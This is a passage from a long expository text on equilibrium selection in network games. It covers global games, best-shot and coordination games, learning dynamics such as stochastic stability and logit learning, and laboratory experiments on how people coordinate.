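3. Given this, investing is a mistake for signals up to 0.245, then up to 0.314, and so on. The limit stops rising at the signal k for which investing pays exactly zero when the other player invests only above k. At that signal the other stays out with probability 1/2, so k − 1/2 = 0.
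4. The same argument from the other end rules out staying out for signals above 1, then above 0.852, and so on down to 1/2.

The only strategy left is to invest if the signal is above 1/2. This cutoff is the same however small the error is. If θ is 0.4 and the error is tiny, both players can be almost certain that each would gain 0.4 if both invested, yet neither invests.

With known payoffs, a player would lose θ by deviating from the equilibrium where both invest and 1 − θ by deviating from the one where neither does, so risk dominance also switches at θ = 1/2. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proves that in games with two players and two actions, players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as noise vanishes. The cutoff is still 1/2 in a large population where investing pays θ − 1 plus the share of others who invest, because a player at the cutoff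 should act as if every possible share were equally likely.

In 2003, David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games of strategic complements with many players and actions. However, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi point out that the noise distribution may affect which equilibrium survives. Galeotti and colleagues cite a more general criticism by Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz, that which equilibrium is selected depends on exactly what kind of incomplete information the analyst assumes.

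### Why scarce resources are different

The argument relies on strategic complements. When players with slightly higher signals know that those with low signals will stay out, they have more reason to stay out too, whereas with strategic substitutes they would have less.

Suppose two neighbours in a best-shot game receive noisy signals of the price of the good. Both buy if the signal is below 0, and neither buys if it is above 1. A player who sees a price just under 1 would gain slightly by buying if the other does not buy. But if the other buys at every price below 1, the player has an almost even chance of being able to borrow the good, which is worth far more. Neither choice can be ruled out at this price or at almost any other between 0 and 1, so the elimination of choices stops after the first step.

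Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, calculate how much noise uniqueness requires. In their model, a large population chooses between an action that pays each player a private amount and another that pays b times the share of players who choose it. The private amounts are normally distributed around an unknown mean. If b is positive, the second action becomes more attractive as more players choose it, and if b is negative, crowding makes it less attractive. When players know almost nothing about the mean beforehand, only one strategy survives for any positive b. For negative b, reducing the noise eventually destroys uniqueness, because a single strategy survives only if the standard deviation of the private amounts is at least |b|/√π, or about 0.56|b|. Below about 0.28|b|, there is not even an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same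 cutoff.

Harrison, in *Global games with strategic substitutes*, proves that vanishing noise selects one equilibrium in a class of games with two actions if the players' payoffs are asymmetric. The players then have different cutoffs, whose order depends on the asymmetry. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018), in *Monotone Global Games*, allow any mixture of complements and substitutes, but their condition on the selected equilibrium becomes stricter as the number of players grows. The proof guarantees only that each of n players assigns a probability of at least 1/n to all the others having lower signals. The equilibrium action must therefore be best even for a player who assigns only a 1/n probability to the others playing their equilibrium actions.

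In a triangle, this means that the buyer must want to buy even if there is a 2/3 probability that somebody else will, so the price must be below 1/3. The other two must be willing not to buy even if there is a 2/3 probability that nobody else will, so the price must be above 2/3. No pure equilibrium meets the condition if all three face the same price.

### Players who know only their own links

Galeotti and colleagues remove much of the multiplicity by assuming that players know how many neighbours they will have, but not who these will be or how many links those neighbours have. Students deciding how many foreign languages to learn for an international career are in this position, as are people deciding whether to get vaccinated. A player's strategy can then depend only on their own number of links, and the analysis covers equilibria in which players with the same number of links behave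 alike.

In the best-shot game, let q be the probability that a given neighbour buys. A player with k links has no neighbour to borrow from with probability (1 − q)^k, and buys if this probability is greater than the price, so only players with few links buy. There is only one such equilibrium, because if more people bought, q would rise and fewer would want to buy.

For example, in a large random network with an average of three links per player and a price of 1/2, players with up to two links buy, those with four or more do not, and those with exactly three buy with a probability of about 0.03. The probability q that a given neighbour buys is then about 0.206, and about 43% of all players buy. On a star, the same approach selects the equilibrium in which the centre borrows.

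When actions are complements, several equilibria can remain even if players have limited knowledge. For example, if being active is worthwhile only when some neighbours are also active, there is an equilibrium in which nobody is active, and there can be others in which players with many links are active.

The prediction also applies only as long as players cannot revise their choices. In the random network above, about 23% of players would find that they had not bought the good and had no neighbour to borrow it from, and many buyers would find that they had not needed to buy it. Altarelli and colleagues object that real users connect to a service, see what is available and change their choices until they reach an equilibrium. These users are then playing a game in which they know their actual situation, and all its equilibria are possible again. The approach is therefore better suited to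 decisions about vaccination than to choosing a wireless access point.

### Mirror-image equilibria

In a network of separate triangles, a criterion that uses only the payoffs and the network cannot select a single pure equilibrium. Swapping two members of a triangle leaves the payoffs and the network unchanged, so the two players' situations are identical. If the criterion selected the equilibrium in which player 1 buys, it would also have to select the one in which player 2 buys. It must therefore select all three pure equilibria of the triangle or none of them.

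None of the criteria above selects a single pure equilibrium here. No pure equilibrium payoff-dominates another, because each player prefers those in which somebody else buys. The losses from deviating are the same in all three equilibria, and so is the potential. Potential maximisation therefore rules out none of the 3^(N/3) pure equilibria in a network of N players. It also rules out none of the pure equilibria of the minority game, because they too all have the same potential.

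A criterion that treats the players alike and selects just one equilibrium has to choose the one in which they all behave alike. Each then buys with a probability p that makes them indifferent. Buying pays 1 − c, and not buying pays 1 − (1 − p)², so

(1 − p)² = c, or p = 1 − √c.

If the price c is 1/4, each player buys with probability 1/2. The probability that nobody buys is 1/8, that exactly one player buys is 3/8, and that more than one buys is 1/2. The symmetric logit path stays at 1/2 for every λ. The result is the same if players know only their own number of links, since everyone has two.

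Each player's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 3/4. In a pure equilibrium the buyer also gets 3/4, but the other two players get 1, so the mixed equilibrium is worse for two players and better for none. In the mixed equilibrium, an average of 150 people in a hundred triangles would buy instead of 100, but an average of 12 or 13 triangles would have no buyer.

Most large irregular networks have no such symmetry, so a criterion can distinguish between their equilibria. Dall'Asta and colleagues found that, of the 48 equilibria in a 20-player network, two had the fewest buyers (four) and only one had the most (twelve).

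### Focal points

When equilibria are tied, people can choose one by using information that the payoffs leave out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had no way to communicate. The most popular answer was the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such solutions focal points. They stand out because of their names, their history or the way people describe the situation, and people choose them because they expect others to do the same.

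In a triangle, the three neighbours might all expect the oldest to buy the book. That expectation selects one of the mirror-image equilibria, and each player needs to know only two other people's ages. The rule "buy unless an older neighbour buys" selects exactly one equilibrium on any network, but players may need to know much more. On a star, an outer player who is younger than the centre must know whether any other outer player is older than the centre. If one is, that player buys, so the centre borrows and all the outer players have to buy.

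Game theory does not explain which rule people will find salient. They might equally expect the richest neighbour to buy, or whoever bought last time. An observer therefore needs to know about the players' culture and history as well as their payoffs.

### Equilibria that are hard to find

Some criteria select an equilibrium that is hard to compute. In a pure equilibrium of the best-shot game, every player has access to the good, so the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is the one with the fewest buyers. Finding that equilibrium is NP-hard.

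Dall'Asta and colleagues describe how a planner could reach a cheapest equilibrium without knowing the network. The planner repeatedly pays a random borrower to buy and lets the others adjust until they reach a new equilibrium. The planner keeps the new equilibrium if it has fewer buyers. If it has d more buyers, the planner keeps it at step t with probability t^(−εd) and otherwise restores the old one. Dall'Asta and colleagues prove that this process eventually ends at a cheapest equilibrium if ε is small enough. For the 20-player network with 128 equilibria described earlier, their proof requires ε to be below 1/512. The planner would then still accept an equilibrium with one extra buyer more than half the time after 10¹⁵⁴ steps.

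Etesami similarly proves that finding the lexicographically smallest equilibrium of a storage network is NP-hard if there are three or more files. Each equilibrium has a list of the distances between all pairs of servers that store different files, ordered from shortest to longest. The lexicographically smallest equilibrium is the one whose list comes first when we compare the lists entry by entry, like words in a dictionary. It seems a natural choice because it puts different files as close together as possible.

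The proof uses the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Each node becomes a server and each colour a file, and every linked pair of servers is closer together than any unlinked pair. In the lexicographically smallest equilibrium, every linked pair stores different files if and only if such a colouring exists. An efficient method for finding this equilibrium would therefore also solve the colouring problem efficiently. With two files, an efficient method exists.

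Harsanyi and Selten's procedure is at least as hard to carry out. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that following the procedure is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

Players who adjust to each other by simple rules, without calculating the selected equilibrium, probably cannot always reach the cheapest best-shot equilibrium quickly. A computer can simulate such players, so if they could, the simulation would efficiently solve an NP-hard problem, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This applies only to the hardest networks. On a star, it is easy to see that the cheapest equilibrium is for the centre to buy, although the centre would prefer that someone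 else did.

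## Selection by learning and adjustment

A forecaster can predict where players will end up by modelling how they adjust to each other, instead of looking for the right equilibrium in the payoffs. The prediction depends on where the players start, what mistakes they make and how much they remember. Some adjustment processes take far longer to reach the equilibrium they tend towards than any real group would play, and others never settle.

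### Best response

In a potential game where every improving move raises the potential by at least g, players who take turns reach a pure equilibrium after at most R/g moves, where R is the difference between the potential's highest and lowest values. In the best-shot game, a player who starts to buy when no neighbour is buying never has a reason to stop, because the neighbours then have no reason to buy. Each player therefore moves at most twice, first to stop buying and then to start again, so N players reach an equilibrium within 2N moves.

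Congestion games can take much longer. In 2004, Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed that some of these games have starting points from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. Payoffs in such games must differ enormously, since R/g would otherwise be too small. Players get closer to an equilibrium with every move, but might not reach it in any realistic amount of time.

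Even when best-response play converges quickly, the equilibrium it reaches can depend on the players' initial actions. In the coordination game described earlier, an active player gets 1 for each active neighbour and an inactive player gets θ for each neighbour. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* simulates this game on random networks with four links per player. At θ = 0.35, a player prefers to be active if at least two neighbours are. The final share of active players rose with the initial share, up to a threshold beyond which everybody became active. Below the threshold, play tended to stop at equilibria in which many players would switch if just one neighbour did.

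These results also count against the earlier selection criterion that assumes players know only their own situation. The game's equilibria under that assumption poorly predicted the outcomes of best response, especially when players differed in their thresholds and numbers of links.

### Rare mistakes

Suppose players usually choose a best response but occasionally make a mistake. They then never settle permanently, because enough mistakes at once can move them from any equilibrium to any other. Some moves need fewer mistakes than others, so players spend more time at some equilibria. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, proposed using this difference to select an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer.

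Suppose 100 hunters play the stag hunt from the previous section. In each round, a hunter goes after stag if more than three-quarters of the group did so in the last round, and after hare otherwise. With probability 1/10, a hunter does the opposite by mistake. If the group is hunting stag, 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make everyone switch to hare, which happens about once in 76,000 rounds. Switching from hare to stag takes 76 simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 10⁵⁴ rounds. The hare equilibrium, which is risk-dominant, is therefore the stochastically stable one.

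The example also shows that this kind of selection can be slow. If 200 hunters follow the same rule, they take about a billion rounds on average to abandon the stag equilibrium. In practice, a group of that size that starts with stag will keep hunting it, and the theory's prediction will be wrong over any period someone could observe.

The answer also depends on mistakes being about equally likely. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the probability of a mistake can vary with the situation, a suitable pattern of mistakes can select any strict equilibrium, so a forecaster needs a reason to assume a particular pattern.

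### Logit learning

A natural assumption is that players make costly mistakes less often, as in the quantal response equilibrium described earlier. In logit learning, which Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, one randomly chosen player at a time revises their action by the same logit rule, with β in place of λ and payoffs that depend on the others' current actions. In a potential game, the long-run probability of any combination of actions x is proportional to

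e^(β × P(x)),

where P is the potential.

To see why, take two combinations x and y that differ only in one player's action. When that player revises, they are e^(β × gain) times as likely to choose y as x, where the gain is the change in their payoff from moving from x to y. In a potential game, this gain equals P(y) − P(x). If y is initially e^(β[P(y) − P(x)]) times as likely as x, moves from x to y are as likely as moves from y to x, so the probabilities stay constant.

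This balance makes the process reversible, meaning that a recording of it would look statistically the same if played backwards. In *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, Betancourt (2025) studies players who meet at random and decide whether to form or cut links, and proves that the process is reversible only if the game is a potential game. Other games generally have no such simple formula for the long-run probabilities.

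In the first server game, users with β = 1 are at one of the two pure equilibria 83% of the time, and users with β = 3 are there 98% of the time. They spend equal time at each, because logit learning makes equilibria with the same potential equally likely.

As β goes to infinity, only combinations with the highest potential remain likely. At any fixed β, however, a lower potential can be more likely overall if exponentially more combinations have it. Betancourt finds that this trade-off between potential and the number of combinations can cause abrupt changes in large networks. In an example with trading firms, a slight reduction in the gains from trade, such as from a small tax, can shift the long-run outcome from a dense network to a sparse one.

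Capacity limits complicate the analysis because a player cannot always move to the unit they want. Fagnani and Franci (2018), in *A game theoretic approach to a network allocation problem*, study computers that store backups for their neighbours and have limited space. They prove that if there is enough space, a version of logit learning eventually places all the data. Under a slightly stronger condition, it also favours the allocations with the highest potential as the noise vanishes. The same kind of noise could free users of the service-provision game who got stuck after bad starts, but their proof does not establish how long this would take.

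### How long players wait

In the earlier example with three servers, the two equilibria have potentials of 9 and 7, and the other two arrangements have 6. To leave the worse equilibrium, one user must make a move that lowers their payoff by 1, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^β) at each revision. Half the time, the next move leads back to it. The users need about 42 revisions on average to reach the better equilibrium when β = 3, but about 44,000 when β = 10. Reducing the noise therefore makes the prediction sharper but also makes the users take longer to reach the predicted equilibrium.

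With many players, the shape of the network can matter more than the noise. Suppose 100 players in a ring play the coordination game with θ = 0.35 and β = 10, starting with nobody active. The potential is highest when everyone is active. An inactive player whose neighbours are also inactive becomes active by mistake about once in 1,100 revisions. Being active is then better for both of that player's neighbours, because each has one active neighbour and 1 is more than 2 × 0.35. Activity therefore usually spreads, and everyone is active within a few thousand revisions.

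If every player is linked to every other, and the payoffs are rescaled so that a player with only active neighbours still gets 2, becoming active is worthwhile only if about 35 others already are. The players can reach that number only through a long run of mistakes, and the average wait is about 10²⁹ revisions. This wait grows exponentially with the number of players, whereas on the ring a larger group offers more places for a successful mistake.

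Glenn Ellison made this point in 1993 for players who interact only with their neighbours on a ring. Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi extended it to general networks in 2010. They found that an innovation spreads quickly when links are mostly local, as in networks based on geography, and much more slowly when many links are long-range. Long-range links help a disease to spread, by contrast.

Random networks belong to the slow type. With four links per player and θ between 1/4 and 1/2, full activity has the highest potential, but one active player is not enough to start a cascade. The simulations in *Coordination problems on networks revisited* reached full activity by starting with very noisy choices and gradually reducing the noise, a schedule that real players have no particular reason to follow.

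Memory can make players more likely to get stuck at low activity. In fictitious play, players respond to how often each neighbour has chosen each action in the past, and those with stronger initial beliefs got stuck more easily. With reinforcement learning, players who updated after every round escaped more easily than players who first averaged over many rounds, because averaging removes the fluctuations needed to escape.

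### Which mistakes players make in the best-shot game

Leonardo Boncinelli and Paolo Pin showed in 2012 that stochastic stability selects very different equilibria in the best-shot game depending on which mistakes are possible. If the only possible mistake is for a buyer to stop buying, the stochastically stable equilibria are those with the most buyers.

In a star with nine outer players, for example, the centre may be the only buyer. If it stops by mistake, an outer player may respond by buying. The centre then has no reason to start again, so the other outer players buy too. One mistake is therefore enough to go from one buyer to nine, while the reverse requires all nine outer players to stop at once.

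If borrowers can also buy by mistake, with about the same probability, both equilibria of the star are stochastically stable. When the outer players are buying, the centre may buy by mistake, and the outer players may all stop before the centre reconsiders. With such mistakes, every pure equilibrium is stochastically stable on any network because, as noted earlier, a series of mistaken purchases and the adjustments that follow can turn any equilibrium into any other.

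If players make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them, as in logit learning, the stable equilibria depend on the price c. A buyer who stops by mistake loses 1 − c, and a borrower who buys by mistake loses c. On the star, the equilibrium with nine buyers is the only stable one if c is above 1/2, and both equilibria are stable if c is below 1/2. The process does not single out the cheaper equilibrium, in which only the centre buys, in any of these cases.

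A planner can do better by choosing the mistakes. In the scheme of Dall'Asta and colleagues described earlier, the planner pays random borrowers to buy. They proved that this ends at a cheapest equilibrium, but only if the schedule is extremely slow, so they also simulated schedules up to 1,000 times as fast on 100 networks of 20 players.

When every player had four links, at least half the runs still reached a cheapest equilibrium at the highest speed. The scheme worked less well on networks where a few players had many links. Those networks had fewer equilibria in which the planner could get stuck (6% of the total, compared with 28%), but these equilibria could have many more buyers than necessary. Paying the best-connected players to buy does not reliably lead to a cheapest equilibrium. In one network, a cheapest equilibrium has four buyers, two of them with only three links each, while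 a player with ten links borrows.

### Learning in the SK game

Players in the SK game choose between two actions, such as two rooms, and like or dislike each other to random degrees. Garnier-Brun and colleagues assume that each player keeps a running score of how much better one action would have been than the other. In each round, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α, adds α times the latest difference, and then chooses the action that is better by this score. If α is 0.01, the score reflects roughly the last 100 rounds, and if α is 1, only the last one.

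If two friends are in different rooms and react only to the last round, each moves to the other's room, and they swap forever. With longer memories, they usually change their minds at different times, so one joins the other and both stay. In large groups with mutual feelings and α = 1, about half the players switched in every round. With long memories, players reached an equilibrium.

With full reciprocity, the average payoff at that equilibrium approached about 1.40 per player in large groups. This is 8% below the maximum of 1.526 but well above the 1.01 that most equilibria yield.

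The average payoff was predictable, but individual payoffs were not. Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran the same game from different starting points and compared how well each player did. The similarity between runs shrank towards zero as the group grew, so in large groups, players who did well in one run were hardly more likely than others to do well in the next. Even someone who knew all the players' feelings could not predict the winners without simulating the process from its exact starting point.

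Learning became less stable as reciprocity fell. When reciprocity was below about 0.4, players' choices kept changing chaotically, although nothing in their environment changed. When feelings were mostly opposed, choices went in cycles. The average payoff from these cycles was positive, so the group did better than it would have at the equilibrium in which everybody tosses a coin, where the average payoff is zero. Players with long memories learned to toss coins only when feelings were exactly opposed.

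Adding a little randomness to players' choices raised the average payoff when reciprocity was high, because it let them leave mediocre equilibria. But it also kept them from settling permanently. They stayed close to one equilibrium for a long time, then moved to a completely different one. These stable periods grew longer the longer the game had been running, a pattern physicists call ageing, so even a long one did not guarantee that behaviour had stopped changing.

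Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that the game is "unlearnable" and that only an all-knowing planner with enormous computing power could do better, but the claim about computing power is too strong. In 2019, Montanari described an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the maximum in time roughly proportional to n², assuming a widely believed conjecture about the SK model. The exact maximum may still be infeasible to compute, but a planner who knew everybody's feelings could do better than the learning players without enormous computing power.

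### Biases and the option to abstain

In the original SK game, no player has a built-in preference for either action. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, show that this is a special case. Their players choose by the logit rule, and the outcome depends on the ratio of the rate at which they forget, α, to the intensity of choice, β. Without biases, learning in a large group always leads to the same point if

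α/β > (1 + η)/2,

where η is the reciprocity. At that point, everybody tosses a coin. Below the threshold, learning leads to one of many stable points if η is positive and usually never settles if η is negative. In an example with 100 players and η = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. Players with a ratio of 0.3 settled on tossing coins, while players with a ratio of 0.1 kept changing their behaviour.

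Chan and Galla then give each player a random bias towards one action. At the stable point, players now favour that action instead of choosing between actions with equal probability, and learning settles there at lower values of α/β than it does without the bias. A player with a strong preference hardly reacts to others, so disturbances die out more easily. Real people usually have some preferences of their own, so the original game underestimates how often learning converges.

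In another version, some players can abstain and pay a small cost to take part, while the rest are committed and must always play. As more players are able to abstain, learning at first becomes less stable, because these players react to others and the committed players don't. When nearly everybody can abstain, however, learning can become stable again. The players who can abstain then take part less often, possibly because there are fewer committed players to profit from.

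Forgetting biases players' choices towards randomness, so the single stable point they reach is a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone keeps making some mistakes. It need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The unique prediction requires assuming that players forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs.

Larger groups make convergence harder in other random games too. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, study games in which each player has many actions and each payoff depends on what everybody does. They calculate that as the number of players grows, the range of conditions under which learning leads to a unique point shrinks to nothing. Players end up at one of many stable points if their interests mostly agree, and in chaos if their interests mostly conflict.

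### Limits that apply to every learning rule

When players initially know only their own payoffs, no rule for learning from each other's actions can quickly reach even an approximate equilibrium in every game. Players who learn this way communicate through their actions, and Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that the amount of communication required can grow exponentially with the number of players. Their result holds for games with two actions per player, even if a small share of the players need not be close to a best response.

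The result is about games in which a player's payoff can depend on everyone else's action in complicated ways, so it does not rule out fast learning on a network where everyone has few neighbours. If every player has two actions, a player with three neighbours has only 16 possible payoffs and could announce them all. The difficulty on such networks is in computing an equilibrium rather than in sharing the information.

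Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different limit in 2001. They considered perfectly rational players who try to predict each other from past actions without knowing each other's exact payoffs. They proved that in games similar to matching pennies, such players cannot reliably learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When one player acts on a prediction, the other sees the action and changes their behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. Players who have reached a strict equilibrium do not have this problem, because a correct prediction gives nobody a reason to change.

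### Bouchaud's case against equilibrium

Bouchaud uses several of these findings to argue that equilibrium is the exception in large economies. Players may get trapped in one of many equilibria, they may never converge, or their efforts to be efficient may make the whole system so fragile that small shocks have large effects.

Several of Bouchaud's examples are networks of firms. In one, a standard market equilibrium always exists, but firms that adjust their prices and output in response to shortages and surpluses may fluctuate forever without reaching it. In another, firms look for cheaper suppliers. Under idealised assumptions they arrive at a unique best network, but limiting how many suppliers a firm can replace at once is enough to create exponentially many equilibria. The equilibrium they reach can then depend on the order in which they switch suppliers.

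Bouchaud argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who assume that an economy quickly reaches a unique, stable equilibrium. This is fair, since proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that players will reach it. But whether convergence is exceptional depends on which games are typical. Rosenthal's congestion games have a potential function, which guarantees that best response ends at an equilibrium, but not that it does so quickly or always reaches the same one. Chaos in the SK game requires low reciprocity, and a model that draws interactions at random can't show how reciprocal real ones are.

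Bouchaud also concedes that there is no "smoking gun". The models show only that crises and large fluctuations could arise without outside shocks, and data have not clearly confirmed any precise prediction. The explanations make different predictions. A system in a fragile state should produce occasional extreme events and long-lasting correlations, while a chaotic one need not.

One estimate is that each price increase by a firm directly triggers about 0.9 further increases by other firms. At that rate, a single increase would lead to about ten in total, and if the figure reached 1, the total would grow without limit. The estimate supports the idea of fragility, but it does not show that firms are out of equilibrium, since a chain of price increases could also be how they move from one equilibrium to the next.

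## What people do in games with many equilibria

In an experiment, researchers choose the payoffs and the network, so they can work out every equilibrium in advance and see whether people reach one. The results depend heavily on how many options people have and on whether their positions differ.

### Buying or borrowing in groups of five

In *Experimental Games on Networks* (2014), Charness, Feri and colleagues paid students in Innsbruck to play a best-shot game in groups of five. Access to the good was worth 100 and buying it cost 50. Forty students played 40 rounds knowing the whole network and their own position in it. In each round, a computer assigned them to new groups and positions and drew one of three networks.

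The first network linked players A, B, C, D and E in a row. The second added a link between B and D, and the third also removed the link between C and D. Each network has three or four pure equilibria. In one equilibrium that all three share, A, C and E buy while B and D borrow. In another, only B and E buy, and the group's total is 400 instead of 350.

The students settled on the more expensive equilibrium, and 87.6% of all individual choices matched it. All five players followed it at once in 36.9% of cases in the first 20 rounds and 68.1% in the last 20, or 52.5% overall. No other equilibrium was played nearly as often.

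A likely reason is that relying on two buyers is riskier. If only B and E are supposed to buy and B doesn't, A, B and C all lose access. When A, C and E buy, a buyer who stops is almost always the only one to lose access. The result also agrees with Boncinelli and Pin's theory, which favours the equilibria with the most buyers if only buyers make mistakes, whereas selecting by total payoff would have given the wrong equilibrium.

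Other students knew only how many links they had and how likely each network was. If players with the same number of links behave alike, this game has a single equilibrium. That equilibrium matched 87.6% of choices when the network with the most links had a probability of 0.2, and 84.0% when that probability was 0.8. Players with two links made most of the deviations, and they had less to lose by deviating. Having several equilibria therefore did not make behaviour less orderly. However, the comparison slightly favours the game with full information, because the researchers could see which of its equilibria fitted best.

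### Choosing how much to contribute

In *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011) found much less equilibrium play in Bramoullé and Kranton's public-goods game. Their 300 students in Utrecht played in groups of four on networks that included a star, a ring and a fully connected group. Groups and positions stayed fixed for the 20 rounds on each network, and after every round players saw all four contributions. Players could contribute any multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1.

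After the first five rounds on each network, groups were in an exact equilibrium only 2.4% of the time, or 5.4% if contributions could be off by up to 0.1. Random contributions would have produced even fewer equilibria. On the star, they would reach one about twice in 100 million rounds, while the groups of students reached one in 4.7% of rounds.

An exact equilibrium lasted three rounds or more in only four of the 224 cases of a group playing on a network. In all four, every player who contributed nothing had at least two neighbours who contributed fully, which is the stability condition Bramoullé and Kranton derived. On the star, the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes never occurred, although it gives a higher average payoff than the one in which all the outer players contribute. As in Innsbruck, people favoured the equilibrium with more contributors.

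The number of options probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Five players with two options each have 32 possible combinations, while four players with 101 options each have about 104 million. But imprecision is not the whole explanation, because even with a tolerance of 0.1, only 30.6% of individual contributions were best responses to what the player's neighbours contributed in the same round.

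Averages can make such play look closer to equilibrium than it is. On the fully connected network, the average payoff was 40.95, almost exactly the equilibrium value of 40.98. But payoffs fell from more than 50 in the first round to less than 35 in the last, so the match comes mainly from averaging over a decline. A player's number of links predicted behaviour more reliably. On the star, for example, outer players contributed 0.56 on average and the centre player 0.34.

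### Roads and markets

When people compete for scarce resources, the number using each one can stay near equilibrium while individuals keep switching. Reinhard Selten and colleagues published an example in 2007, in which groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2m units of time with m drivers on it, and the side road took 12 + 3s with s drivers. In a pure equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and six take the side road, and everyone's journey takes 30 units. There are 18,564 ways to choose the six, and each gives a strict equilibrium.

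In 12 groups, the average number of drivers on each road was very close to equilibrium. The numbers still fluctuated at the end, and people who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Telling drivers the travel times on both roads, instead of only the one they took, reduced the fluctuations slightly. The averages alone are weak evidence that a group has reached a pure equilibrium. If every driver took the side road with probability 1/3, six would take it on average, but exactly six would take it only about 20% of the time.

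Market-entry experiments show a similar pattern. In 1995, James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale had groups of 20 people decide whether to enter a market whose capacity c changed from round to round. Staying out paid 1, and entering paid 1 + 2(c − m), where m was the number of entrants. When c is 9, the game has 293,930 pure equilibria, each with eight or nine entrants. The number of entrants closely tracked the capacity, but individuals did not follow any common rule.

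Individuals were much easier to predict in the Innsbruck best-shot game, where players had different positions in the network. Player B could borrow from more people than A could, so it made sense for A to buy. The drivers were all in the same position, so the payoffs didn't determine which six should take the side road.

### When one equilibrium is best for everyone

People can also fail to coordinate when they all prefer the same equilibrium. In an experiment that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7, and any effort above the lowest in the group was wasted. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is. Each player earned $1.30 per round if all chose 7, but $0.70 if all chose 1. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort fell to 1 in every group within ten rounds. Most pairs who kept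 the same partner reached 7.

Charness and colleagues studied the same tension on networks. In their game of complements, staying inactive paid 50 and being active paid 33.3 for each active neighbour, so being active paid more only with at least two active neighbours. On the row of five with the extra link, B, C and D are all linked to each other. In a pure equilibrium, either these three are active or nobody is.

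When students knew the network, B, C and D were active 74.0% of the time. The computer drew groups from four separate pools of ten students, and three of these pools mostly reached the active equilibrium. In the fourth, activity among B, C and D had dropped to 11.1% by the last ten rounds.

A little uncertainty made coordination much harder. Charness and colleagues told another 40 students only how many links they had and that there was a 95% chance that they were in this network. Activity began at a similar level but declined, and it collapsed in half of the pools. When the probability was 80%, only 14.9% of players with three links were still active in the last ten rounds. Noisy signals have a similar effect in a global game, but here the uncertainty was about the network.

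The structure of the network also affected which equilibrium people reached. In another experiment, 180 students played the same game on networks of 20 people. They knew the network and how many links they had, but not their position in it. All three networks had the same two pure equilibria, one in which nobody was active and one in which everybody with at least two links was active. On a network with 20 links, activity declined sharply in two of three sessions, and players with two links were active only about 25% of the time overall. On two networks with 27 links, players with two links were active 88.1% and 92.9% of the time, probably because the extra links raised the payoff from successful coordination.

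### Colouring a network

Kearns, Suri and Montfort, in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, report experiments on larger networks. In January 2006, students worked in groups of 38, where each student controlled one node and tried to choose a colour different from all their neighbours' colours. They could change colour at any time for five minutes, and had only the minimum number of colours needed for a solution. They solved 31 of 38 trials, half of these within 44 seconds.

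The equilibria include every solution, but also many colourings in which some neighbours clash. Suppose players on a ring choose between two colours and each is paid only for differing from their own neighbours, as in one of the two sessions. A player with one red neighbour and one blue neighbour clashes with one of them either way, so switching gains nothing. If everyone chose once and simultaneously, a ring of 38 players would have about 87 million pure equilibria, only two of which are solutions.

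None of the failures is a strict equilibrium, and the students found ways out of them. Many reported deliberately creating a clash to get the group out of a deadlock, and the records contain 181 cases in which a student with no clash created one. These moves work like the random mistakes that help simulated learners escape poor equilibria.

The table shows how the network affected the results, with unsolved trials counted as 300 seconds. The last column gives the average number of colour changes that a simple computer rule needed. The rule repeatedly picks a node with a clash and gives it a colour that no neighbour has, or a random colour if no such colour is available. In the last two networks, which grew one node at a time, new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links.

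| Network | Colours | Solved | Average time (seconds) | Changes by computer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two hubs | 2 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Grown network, 2 links per new node | 3 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
| Grown network, 3 links per new node | 4 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

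The ring-based networks that people found easiest were the hardest for the computer rule, so a forecaster who relied on simulated learners of this kind would have ranked the difficulty of these networks in reverse.

The task was not easier on networks with more solutions either. Each ring-based network has only two solutions, which differ by swapping the colours. The two grown networks have at least 6 and at least 24, since any rearrangement of the colours gives another solution, yet people found them harder. The two kinds of network also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of solutions. Students solved the ring-based networks faster when they could see the whole network instead of only their neighbours, but with the same view they failed in all four trials on the grown networks.

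### A selection rule tested on many games

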